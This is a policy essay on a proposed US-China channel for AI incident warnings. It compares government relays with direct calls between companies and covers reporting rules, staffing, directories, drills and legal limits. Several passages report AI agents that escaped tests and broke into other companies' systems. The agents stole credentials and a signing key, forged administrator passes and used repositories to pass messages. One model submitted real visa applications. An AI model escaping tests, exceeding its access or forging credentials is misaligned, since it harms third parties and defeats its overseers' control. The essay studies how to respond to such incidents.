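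The Chinese pair would be the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that also oversees security assessments of AI models before release. The foreign ministry is the State Department's natural counterpart but lacks technical expertise. CAC has that expertise and is close to China's senior leaders, so Elmgren and Koh also consider letting it lead. CAC is both a state agency and a Communist Party organ, and they recommend that it take part as a state agency.

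American officials would probably worry about sending details of a weakness to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), because it also censors the internet. Using a foreign ministry official as the point of contact could make the arrangement less awkward, but the information would still have to reach CAC's engineers to be useful. A rule limiting messages to what the recipient needs to stop an incident would offer better protection than the choice of which agency hosts the channel.

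IAPS also recommends different hosts from the agencies that have led the talks so far. Once the agreement is complete, Bessent could hand the American end to the State Department and CAISI, and the commerce ministry could hand the Chinese end to the foreign ministry and CAC. But agencies don't always give up prominent projects willingly, and neither government has publicly said it plans such a transfer.

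### Objections to the channel

Washington worries that Beijing would demand something in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to feel roughly equally exposed to AI accidents, since neither would then see the channel as a favor to the other. They find some evidence that Beijing feels exposed. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has expressed concern about technology getting out of control. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos also seems to have made the Trump administration more worried about frontier models.

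Huxiu's commentator raises the opposite concern, that Washington would decide on its own which incidents require notice. If American officials could declare that a Chinese developer's accident met the threshold, they could use the channel to demand explanations. Voluntary notice avoids this problem because each government decides for itself when to send a message. The commentator's other concern is that neither side could check how serious an accident had been, and voluntary notice does not solve this. Companies keep their code and most of their internal records secret, so a government that received a reassuring message would have to rely largely on the sender's account.

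The political scientist Christopher LaRoche, whose criticism EconoTimes summarizes, is more concerned about what happens after a message arrives. He argues that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond to an AI incident and could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If Washington warned Beijing about a runaway agent, for example, and Chinese operators then disconnected several American-owned services as a precaution, American officials might mistake this for retaliation. The two governments could practice such cases together and agree to announce drastic protective steps through the channel.

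Fragmented bureaucracies could slow the channel down even if both governments wanted to use it. An AI agent's attack on a bank through a cloud service would be a cybersecurity incident, a product failure and a diplomatic problem. The Treasury, the State Department, CAISI and the intelligence agencies could each claim part of it in Washington, as could the commerce and foreign ministries, CAC and the security services in Beijing. The IAPS design deals with this by pairing a foreign ministry with a technical agency in each country, but a message from one group of engineers to the other would then have to pass through two sets of diplomats. It would be faster to have a single duty office in each capital, with permission to send a basic technical notice before other agencies had approved a political statement.

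A civilian channel for technical facts might also not cover military incidents involving AI. Huxiu relays a CNN report that an AI chatbot led American intelligence analysts to conclude, wrongly, that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. US forces were reportedly preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst stopped the operation. If the story is accurate, this was one such incident, and a serious AI failure. Huxiu's commentator suggests that the near miss prompted the AI channel, based mainly on the order of the dates, but neither government has confirmed a connection. At the September summit, the two militaries separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an incident did not clearly belong to either channel, someone would have to decide which to use.

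Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more positive. He told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that the mechanism would only require the countries to recognize shared vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. He also wants designated points of contact and agreed categories of incidents, which could help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. Both ideas are modest enough to try soon, and a few months of test messages would show whether the contacts respond.

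Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, doubts that the countries would use the mechanism effectively. He agrees that it is an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but points out that private companies have no part in it. Godek and Elmgren would include industry representatives in some of their dialogue's working groups. That would let developers help write the definitions and procedures, but an engineer who discovered a runaway agent would still need a way to warn the officials on duty.

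## How company contacts could connect to the government channel

The two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents but did not say how a company's warning would reach it. One option is a government relay, in which the company tells only its own government and officials pass the warning through the channel. Another is a parallel call, in which the company contacts the other company directly and both governments hear at the same time. A more cautious version is a backup call, which a company makes only if the government channel is silent or too slow.

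### One message, three routes

Suppose again that an OpenAI agent escapes from a test and starts running programs on Alibaba's cloud. OpenAI's staff know which account the agent is using and have written a short message asking Alibaba to suspend that account. We can compare the routes by measuring the time from when the message is ready until an Alibaba engineer who can suspend the account has read the message and believes it.

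The governments have not said who will staff the channel, so the relay below uses the agencies that Elmgren and Koh suggest. The message changes hands five times. All the durations are assumptions. The short ones assume that each office has someone on duty who is allowed to forward a technical notice, and the long ones assume that staff at each office consult their superiors first.

| Handover | Shortest time | Longest time | What could delay or change the message |
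|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to CAISI | 15 minutes | 4 hours | OpenAI's lawyers tone down the account |
| CAISI to the State Department | 30 minutes | 12 hours | Other agencies ask to see it, or remove details |
| State Department to Chinese foreign ministry | 10 minutes | 24 hours | Nobody answers, or a translator misunderstands a technical term |
| Foreign ministry to CAC | 30 minutes | 12 hours | Diplomats wait for instructions |
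| CAC to Alibaba | 15 minutes | 4 hours | CAC wants the agent watched instead of stopped |
| **Total** | **1 hour 40 minutes** | **56 hours** | |

If the agent in Alibaba's cloud worked as fast as those that broke into Hugging Face, it would perform about 240 more actions during a perfect relay and about 8,200 during one in which every office hesitated. In the slow case, the three middle handovers, between offices that run neither the agent nor the servers, take 48 of the 56 hours.

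Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes what would make the government channel slow. It argues that unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize the next step, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process." IAPS's *Operationalizing U.S.-China AI Incident Notification* recommends one simple fix, a standard text template that would save time on drafting and translation. Elmgren and Koh also favor CAC partly because it could send a notice to technical staff without first passing it up the political hierarchy.

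OpenAI could protect the message against changes by signing it with its private key, as long as the original text was sent with the translation. But a signature would not stop an office from delaying or withholding the message.

In a parallel call, OpenAI's duty officer would contact Alibaba's directly, while a colleague sent the same text to CAISI. Alibaba would forward its copy to CAC. Each company would inform its own government because an American company that wrote straight to a Chinese regulator would probably alarm officials in both capitals. The message would still be sent three times, but Alibaba could act after the first. That might take 10 minutes if the companies had already exchanged keys, or four hours if Alibaba's duty officer had to wake a manager and ask CAC for permission. The governments could meanwhile use their channel to discuss whether the escape was an accident.

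Fewer people could interfere with a parallel call. OpenAI's managers could delay it, US officials could ask OpenAI to hold off if they heard about it beforehand, and Alibaba could refuse to act on it. No intermediary could shorten or reword the message.

With a backup call, OpenAI would start the relay, then call Alibaba itself if it had no confirmation within, say, two hours that Alibaba had received the message. The message would take an hour and 40 minutes to arrive if the relay ran at its fastest, and six hours at most. Many people could still delay it, and OpenAI couldn't see which of them had the message.

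| Route | Handovers before Alibaba can act | Assumed time | Further actions by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government relay | 5 | 1 hour 40 minutes to 56 hours | 240 to 8,200 |
| Parallel call | 1 | 10 minutes to 4 hours | 25 to 590 |
| Backup call | 2 to 5 | 1 hour 40 minutes to 6 hours | 240 to 880 |

A backup call can't be faster than a parallel one, whatever times one assumes. Let $T$ be the time the relay takes, $c$ the time a direct call takes, and $w$ the time a company waits before calling. If the relay runs alongside the direct call, Alibaba hears after whichever is shorter:

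$$\min(T,\ c) \le \min(T,\ w + c)$$

The left side is the parallel call and the right side is the backup call. Waiting can only add time, so any reason to prefer the backup call must be political. Washington and Beijing might accept company contacts more readily if officials always had the first chance to handle an incident. They would then have to agree on a deadline in advance. Otherwise OpenAI would have to judge during an emergency whether its own government had been silent long enough, and officials still debating the message could see the call as defiance.

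The relay could be faster than the parallel call in one case, if Alibaba would do nothing without CAC's approval. A request from CAC would then get quicker results than one from OpenAI. But the relay would have to run at close to its top speed, and neither government has shown that it can do that.

### What developers must report at home

The relay works only if the government learns of the incident, and current laws often would not require a company to report it. California's SB 53, a frontier-model safety law, took effect in January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in effect since November 2025, cover companies that run computer networks in general and were not written for AI.

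| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The state's emergency services office, or an authority such as the police if lives are at risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A "critical safety incident," which in most categories requires actual harm |
| New York, RAISE Act | The state government | 72 hours | The same definition |
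| China, cybersecurity incident rules | The provincial office of CAC, or the sector's regulator and the police for critical infrastructure | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | A "relatively major" incident, such as a leak of a million people's data or a direct loss of 5 million yuan (about $700,000) |

If an OpenAI agent spent an hour on Alibaba's servers, the incident would probably meet none of these thresholds. Even the break-in at Hugging Face did not qualify, according to California officials cited in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI still notified European Union authorities about that break-in.

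Another problem is that state reports go to California's emergency services office, which may pass them on to the federal government but does not have to. If a company did only what SB 53 requires, the federal government could therefore have nothing to send to the Chinese government.

Federal officials are trying to fill this gap. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had failed to load a practice copy of a US government form, found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, and that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force asked Emil Michael,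 a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process for these disclosures. The government's published practices for handling incidents are voluntary.

A federal process would give the relay a proper starting point. But if developers reported to Michael's department first, a warning about a runaway agent would reach Beijing through the American military, even if civilian agencies ran the channel, as Elmgren and Koh recommend. Chinese officials might then find it harder to believe that the agent had escaped by accident.

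Chinese rules call for faster reporting, but their criteria are damage to networks and data, not whether an AI system is under control. Separate Chinese rules require generative AI providers to report illegal content and misuse by their users. The Future of Life Institute notes that those duties are not directly tied to catastrophic events.

A warning that started in China could also take longer to reach the United States. If a Moonshot agent got into Amazon's cloud and Moonshot reported it under the cybersecurity rules, the report would go through six handovers: to CAC's Beijing office, CAC's national headquarters, the foreign ministry, the State Department, CAISI and then Amazon.

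None of the American or Chinese rules described here requires a developer to tell a foreign company anything, and the companies' voluntary promises are mostly to inform governments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had promised by late 2025 to notify the US government if a model needed more than Anthropic's second level of safeguards. Google DeepMind aimed to tell the authorities about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety.

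Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting within both countries is underdeveloped, but think the governments should set up the channel anyway because AI risks are growing quickly. That is reasonable, but until that reporting improves, the relay would depend on companies volunteering bad news.

### Whom Anthropic and OpenAI told first

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the companies "promptly reported these weaknesses to the US government" and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The statement does not mention warning foreign companies.

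*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and cybersecurity agency, about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials worried that China could steal the results. The matter stayed secret for months, until the NSA issued a public warning on December 2, sooner than the companies had expected.

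The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect Chinese users of the same cryptography as much as American ones. As far as public accounts show, Chinese companies learned about them when everyone else did.

This is good evidence that leading American developers take a discovery with national security implications to the US government first, but weaker evidence of what they would do in an emergency. By the companies' account, the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, and an early leak could have helped attackers, so months of consultation made some sense. In July, when OpenAI found another company's credentials among its agents' files, it contacted that company the same day. Whom a developer contacts first seems to depend on whether there is an identifiable victim who can act immediately.

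A runaway agent on Alibaba's cloud would combine features of both cases. The victim could act on a warning, but the victim would be Chinese, and the warning would contain information about an American model's abilities. The Hugging Face case suggests that OpenAI would want to call, and the cryptography case suggests that it would ask the US government first. If the government took as long to decide as it did about the cryptography, the call would come too late to help.

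The governments could avoid this by agreeing beforehand on a narrow kind of message that companies may send without asking. A message with the technical identifiers and a request to suspend an account would be enough in most cases where a call is useful. Anything about how the model escaped, or what else it could do, would still go through officials.

### The argument for direct links

The case for letting companies call each other has three premises, and they are not equally strong.

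The first is that some incidents move faster than governments can. In one scenario from Lawfare, an American legal website, an AI system from a third country gathers money and probes critical infrastructure, and Washington and Beijing "may have only minutes" to respond together. The scenario is an argument for a government hotline, but no version of the five-step relay works in minutes. A critic could answer that the governments should fix the relay instead, since a single duty office in each capital would reduce it to three handovers. Two of those would still be between a company and an office that can't suspend an account, so the direct call would keep some advantage. The bigger limit on this premise is that a fast call saves little time if the developer takes a week to notice its agent is missing, as OpenAI did in July.

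The second premise is that the companies' engineers understand the systems best. Singer calls frontier developers the world's foremost experts on their own products and wants the US government to use that expertise in its talks with China, while keeping the companies' interests in mind. In an emergency, that expertise matters mainly for follow-up questions. An Alibaba engineer might ask whether the agent usually leaves a second copy of itself running, and an OpenAI engineer could answer in a sentence. Sending the question and answer through the relay would take ten handovers, or at least 3 hours and 20 minutes on the assumptions above.

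Singer's warning about interests also applies here, because OpenAI would have reasons to understate its accident and Alibaba would have no easy way to check. Sending the same text to CAISI would help, since it would be riskier for OpenAI to mislead its own government as well as a competitor.

The last premise, that companies could keep talking when diplomats are not, is the weakest part of the argument. Its appeal is that calls on the older government lines have often gone unanswered. But a government that wants to show its anger can tell its companies to stop answering too, and export rules have already cut Huawei off from an international directory of security teams. Company contacts might survive a minor quarrel that nobody thought to extend to them, but it would be unwise to count on them in a more serious one.

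Even without the last premise, speed and technical knowledge are enough to justify a direct call, as long as someone at the other company is allowed to act on it.

### Objections

The objection that private companies should not conduct foreign policy is right about some messages. OpenAI should not promise Alibaba that the US government had nothing to do with an intrusion, because it may not know, and it should not accuse the Chinese government of anything. But cloud companies routinely handle abuse complaints from strangers, including requests to suspend accounts. A workable rule would limit companies to sharing facts about their own systems and making requests about the recipient's systems, and would leave questions about blame, compensation or a state's intentions to the governments.

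It is harder to keep the recipient from reading a company's message as its government's. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that if the United States treats frontier AI only as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will see every tie between an American developer and its government as evidence of containment. The cryptography statement is a recent example of such a tie. The companies consulted the government on the statement's timing and contents, and the White House promoted it on social media alongside a statement from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to "America's commercial leadership and our national security" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026). A Chinese official who had read Clayton's statement would have good reason to assume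 that Washington had approved whatever OpenAI told Alibaba.

A parallel call addresses this suspicion better than a backup call. OpenAI would say openly that the U.S. government had a copy, and Chinese officials could compare the copy they got from Alibaba with what the State Department told them. A backup call would come after hours of official silence and might look as if Washington was trying to communicate unofficially.

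Comparing copies only helps if they agree, and official and company messages can easily diverge, as they did in the week of the cryptography warnings. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic announced that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Two days later, the NSA told organizations to move quickly to that kind of encryption. Both positions were defensible, because independent cryptographers considered Anthropic's attack impractical and the NSA's warning concerned weaknesses in older cryptography. But Anthropic and OpenAI did not publicly explain until Saturday that the two findings were unrelated.

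The government's messages also seemed to conflict. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026), but in a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity offices that day, it said they did not present "an immediate and widespread threat." Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*, point out that the more urgent advice was for operators of the most sensitive government networks, which explains part of the difference. Still, Caputo and colleagues report that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged.

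All of these people were on the same side and spoke the same language. If two companies and two governments described an escaped agent in English and Chinese, their accounts would probably contradict each other. The parties could reduce contradictions by numbering each incident, sending everyone identical text and labeling later messages as corrections. The governments could also leave the technical description to the companies and comment only on intent. If OpenAI reported 40 affected servers and later found 60, Chinese officials might suspect that it had hidden the other 20. A numbered correction would make the new figure look like normal progress in an investigation.

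The remaining objection is that Chinese companies may be unable to act independently of the state. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it has points of contact at government agencies and a procedure for reaching them at any hour. Alibaba, a much larger company, can very likely reach officials just as quickly. An American developer should assume that the Cyberspace Administration of China will see whatever it sends to a Chinese company.

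This would be a serious problem for a secret link between companies, but in a parallel call both governments get the message. Alibaba also has commercial reasons to remove an intruder from its cloud, and may not need a ministry's permission to suspend an account that somebody opened with a stolen password. Even if officials barred it from telling OpenAI what the agent had done on the servers, the call would still have stopped the agent.

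Chinese participation would also depend on who wrote the rules. Cai Cuihong, who studies AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, supports mechanisms for incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning. But she writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone, as quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. If OpenAI and Anthropic drafted a message format and then invited Alibaba to sign it, they would face this objection. If engineers from both countries drafted the format together, China would be more likely to accept it, and each government could then attach it to the channel as its own.

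## Who would answer, and with what authority

A designated contact must understand a message well enough to know what to do with it, and must have the authority to tell the other company what has happened and to stop something, such as an account, a server or a test. An Alibaba engineer who understood OpenAI's warning but couldn't suspend the agent's account would have to find a manager while the agent kept running.

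When an accident at one company harms another, the first company's contact mainly needs the authority to disclose information, and the second's needs the authority to act. Nobody knows in advance which role a company will have, so every contact needs both kinds of authority, or quick access to someone who has them.

### The candidates

Companies divide these powers differently, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

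| Candidate | What they know | What they may disclose | What they can order stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security team on call | Alerts, logs, accounts and addresses | Technical identifiers, if a standing rule allows it | Accounts, servers and usually tests |
| Head of safety | How a model behaves and what it can do | Test results, within confidentiality rules | Sometimes a test, rarely a customer's service |
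| Legal department | Laws, contracts and past disclosures | Little directly, but it approves what others send | Nothing directly |
| Government affairs | Which officials to tell, and how they may react | Statements that management has approved | Nothing |
| Chief executive | The company's overall position, but few details | Almost anything the law allows | Almost anything |

The security team is the best choice for receiving messages. It already has someone on duty and deals with warnings from strangers, and it can usually block an account without asking anyone. However, security staff may misjudge what a model's behavior means. In June, OpenAI's on-call team correctly traced suspicious activity to the cyberattack tests and saw that agents were using a software server as a message board, but it missed how serious that was and let the tests continue. A researcher who studies model behavior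 might have reacted differently, so the duty officer needs to be able to wake one.

The head of safety could be that researcher, but often has less authority than the title suggests. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. Neither arrangement would help much if an agent had to be stopped urgently in the middle of the night.

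Lawyers will be involved whether or not they are the ones who answer the phone. OpenAI's outside counsel helped run the response in July, and the security firm CrowdStrike worked partly for the lawyers. Lawyers could help most by approving the agreed form of the first message months before an emergency.

Government affairs staff would be busy with their own country's officials. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the leaders of the White House's AI task force warning companies that "delayed notification" will not be tolerated. The leaders meant notification of the US government, so these staff would give Washington the same message in a parallel call.

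A chief executive could approve any message or shutdown, but may be on a plane and would have to ask an engineer what to say. A call from Sam Altman to the head of Alibaba would also look like diplomacy, which would make a false alarm more embarrassing. It makes more sense to involve the chief executive only in decisions that affect a whole product.

OpenAI's July response suggests how to divide the power to act. In the first hours of July 20, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 software repositories the agents were using to pass messages. OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the research model until July 25. A duty officer could have standing permission to suspend an account or pause a test. A senior manager on call could decide whether to disconnect a paying customer's servers, and only the chief executive could withdraw a model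 from the public.

### OpenAI's rules on warning others

OpenAI announced in August that it was adding a protocol for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. The protocol will set out who makes major decisions, including whether to pause an activity, isolate a system or restore it. It will also cover "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate." The announcement leaves open who will decide, how fast, and whether OpenAI would notify an affected party in Hangzhou as soon as one in New York.

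The protocol will list behaviors that staff must escalate, including an agent getting around a third party's security controls. That behavior always involves an outside company to warn, so OpenAI could require the duty officer to contact the company instead of deciding each time whether to warn it.

OpenAI already has a rule like this for its own experiments. Its most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. If the same rule applied to warnings, the duty officer would send the first message unless someone could rule out within 30 minutes that an agent was inside another company's systems. At the speed of the July agents, that delay would allow about 75 actions.

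OpenAI estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If the estimate is right and staff had then paused the tests, Hugging Face would not have needed a warning. But on July 9 the agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, so OpenAI might still have needed to warn someone else.

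### The safety teams due by December 31

Six American companies will soon have new staff who could run an emergency point of contact. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have promised the White House that by December 31, 2026, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor. They must also announce a timetable for technical controls by that date and have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. They aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review their compliance (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

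The promises carry out the accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the internal team's job is to check that a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that staff fix any problems. That job is closer to inspection than to answering emergency calls, but the team could still check that the emergency number works, that keys are current and that somebody answers at night.

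Neither the accord's four layers of control nor the new deadlines include a contact for other companies, American or Chinese. The minimum standards would be a good place to add one. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House saying the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." A company whose controls fail in this way needs to tell the systems' owner. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could try a common message format among themselves first. All of this is voluntary, though Trump has called the accord morally binding.

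### Nights, weekends and staff

Beijing is 16 hours ahead of San Francisco in winter and 15 in summer. If companies in both cities work from nine to six on weekdays, their hours overlap only in winter, from 5 to 6 p.m. in San Francisco, which is 9 to 10 a.m. the next day in Beijing. This gives them four shared hours a week, because Friday evening in San Francisco is Saturday morning in Beijing. An emergency that is equally likely to begin at any hour has a 73 percent chance of beginning while the other company's office is closed.

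The alert that led OpenAI to its runaway agents went off at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, which was 8:03 that evening in Beijing.

Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes 168 staff hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If each person misses 30 of the year's 260 working days for holidays, vacation and illness, the company needs about 4.75 people, so it would hire five.

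The people answering calls would have little to do. In the earlier example of false alarms, one American developer made about 59 calls a year, most of them mistaken. If six American developers each made that many and divided them evenly among six Chinese companies, each Chinese company would receive 59. At two hours per call, the work would take 118 hours a year, or about 6 percent of one person's working time.

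An on-call rota suits this workload better. Four engineers with other daytime jobs could each carry the phone for 13 weeks a year. They would need a backup, because people sleep through calls. If the person on duty and the backup each miss one call in ten, independently, both miss one call in a hundred. People in the same city tend to sleep at the same hours, so their missed calls would not be independent, and the backup should preferably work in another time zone. Google and Alibaba could arrange this easily because they have offices on several continents, but a younger company with nearly all its engineers in one city would find it harder.

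### One directory instead of 36 arrangements

Six companies on each side form 36 American-Chinese pairs. If every pair made its own arrangement, a company that changed its number would have to tell six others. If each of the 12 companies changed a number or key twice a year, they would have to send 144 notices, any of which could get lost. A shared directory would have 12 entries and need 24 updates a year.

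These updates matter because safety staff and teams change often. OpenAI has dissolved three safety groups (superalignment, AGI readiness and preparedness), according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. A Chinese company that had saved the preparedness team's number would now need a new one, even though that team existed to anticipate events like the Hugging Face break-in. Security duty desks tend to survive reorganizations because the company needs them every day, which is another reason to make them the point of contact.

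A directory also needs an operator whom both sides trust to keep it accurate. The operator would publish phone numbers and public keys and promptly remove old ones, so it would not need to see any messages. The companies should keep their own copies in case the directory goes offline or the operator expels a member.

### Language and proof of identity

Many engineers at Chinese AI companies read technical English well, but a phone call at 3 a.m. is harder to follow than a paper. A form with the same numbered fields in English and Chinese would avoid most of this difficulty, because internet addresses and account numbers need no translation. Some ordinary words are harder to translate. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, means both "safety" and "security," so a request for the safety team could easily reach building security instead. Chinese also counts large numbers in units of ten thousand,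 which makes errors by a factor of ten common in hurried translation. Times should be in Universal Time, since "Saturday night" in San Francisco is already Sunday in Beijing.

Voices are easy to fake, so a duty officer should check the message's cryptographic signature, then hang up and call the number in the directory, not one the caller supplies. The proof needed depends on the request. Alibaba could search its logs for an address after a single signed message, but should also call back before disconnecting a customer.

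The July break-in exposed a weakness in this method. OpenAI's agents stole credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging service, which could have let them read messages or pose as the company's staff. They also stole a signing key from OpenAI's software server and used it to forge administrator passes that the server accepted. On July 19, agents running on a different model found the same key in leftover files and used it the same way.

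If the emergency contact's key had been on a connected system, a runaway agent might have used it too. It could have sent Alibaba a correctly signed message saying the incident was over. Each company should therefore keep the contact's key on a device not connected to its network, and require a second employee to confirm any message that withdraws a warning.

### Test calls and drills

A test call shows whether the number works, the key is valid and somebody answers. If a number can stop working on any day and the companies test monthly, a failure will go unnoticed for about two weeks on average. If they test every six months, the average will be about three months.

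It takes many calls to show that a contact is reliable. Suppose a contact answers only 90 percent of the time. The chance that it answers 29 random calls in a row is

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$$

so after 29 successes, the other company could be fairly confident that the true rate is higher than 90 percent. Weekly calls would provide that evidence in about seven months, and monthly calls in nearly two and a half years. The calls have to come at random hours. A contact that answers every Tuesday at 9 a.m. has shown only that somebody is in the office on Tuesdays.

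A drill also tests whether the people who answer have the authority to act. OpenAI could run a harmless program under a test account on Alibaba's cloud, then send a signed warning about it. The companies would record how long Alibaba took to acknowledge the message, verify the sender, find the account and suspend it. If the first three steps took ten minutes and the last took five hours, the problem would be getting permission, which a better phone line would not fix. Some drills should include a manager who doesn't answer or a forged message that staff ought to reject.

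Six pairs could practice at the same time, with each American company partnered with a different Chinese one. At one round per quarter, all 36 pairs could practice in six rounds, or 18 months. The companies should tell both governments beforehand, because an official who came across a drill message might otherwise mistake it for a real attack.

### The Chinese end of the line

The largest Chinese developers already have offices that could receive a warning. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance each run a security response center, where outside researchers can report flaws and earn rewards. The staff are used to judging whether a stranger's technical claim is real. But these centers mostly handle flaws in websites and apps, and an AI agent on the company's cloud might be another department's responsibility. Younger developers, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, have less infrastructure for handling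 outside reports.

Chinese rules encourage companies to build more capacity to respond to emergencies. Zhang and colleagues describe a recommended national standard from April 2025 that calls on generative AI providers to have mechanisms for rapid emergency response. In the industry commitments of December 2024, companies promised to manage security vulnerabilities and fix them promptly, and five more companies signed the updated version in July 2025. These measures give a Chinese duty officer a reason to stop a dangerous process, but they don't authorize the officer to explain the process to an American competitor.

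Government affairs staff would have a bigger role at Chinese companies than at American ones. China requires developers to register public-facing models that could influence public opinion, so they already have employees who deal with regulators. An Alibaba duty officer would probably call one of those colleagues early. The Cyberspace Administration of China could remove much of the resulting delay by issuing a standing instruction that companies may suspend an intruder's account first and report it afterward.

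Large private companies in China usually also have a Communist Party committee, because the Party's constitution calls for a Party organization wherever at least three full members work. In state-owned companies, these committees take part in major decisions. Their role in private companies varies and is hard to see from outside. A committee is unlikely to have a view on which server to disconnect, but a manager deciding how much to tell OpenAI might well want its support. American companies should therefore expect a Chinese contact to have less authority to share information than to act, and should first ask for an action that the contact can take without explaining anything.

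The state-backed China AI Industry Alliance, which oversaw the 2024 commitments, could keep the Chinese half of the directory. Its backing would reassure Chinese companies that they may take part, but it might make American companies more wary.

### The risk to the person who answers

A contact has to pass sensitive information to outsiders quickly, and doing so can end their career. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all three had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

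OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust." According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but it has not publicly explained what the researchers did. The first press reports, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), said the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

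The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, an evaluator the company had brought in. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they had before.

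The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI says employees who worked with outsiders broke rules that the company considered clear. Korbak says he had permission to talk to an outsider, but that this didn't protect him when the company objected to how he did it. A duty officer would have reason to worry either way, and a message to Alibaba would attract far more suspicion than one to an American evaluator. An employee who feared dismissal would probably ask a manager before sending anything, and the manager might ask a lawyer.

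A Chinese contact would have similar worries about an employer, and both contacts could face legal liability as well.

Companies could reduce the risk by putting the contact's authority in writing. Each company would list the fields that the duty officer may fill in without asking, and promise not to punish honest mistakes made within them. A second employee could confirm each outgoing message, so that nobody takes sole responsibility for contacting a competitor. The company should also keep a copy of everything sent, and someone outside the contact's chain of command should review that record if a dispute arises. Anyone who wanted to send more than the listed fields would still need permission, and would know this in advance.

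## What American and Chinese law allow companies to tell each other

Neither American nor Chinese law appears to forbid a company from telling a foreign competitor that something has happened, when it happened and what the competitor should switch off, unless the event is an official secret. Several rules restrict the details an engineer might want to add, such as how a thief got in or how to run a stolen model. Other rules don't restrict ordinary warnings, but the penalties for misjudging those rules are heavy enough to make lawyers hesitate.

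### Export controls and the Entity List

American export controls cover information as well as goods. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, define "technology" as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing, operating, maintaining or repairing an item. Emailing such information to Beijing or reading it over the phone to someone there counts as an export. The regulations generally don't cover published information, including the weights of an open model.

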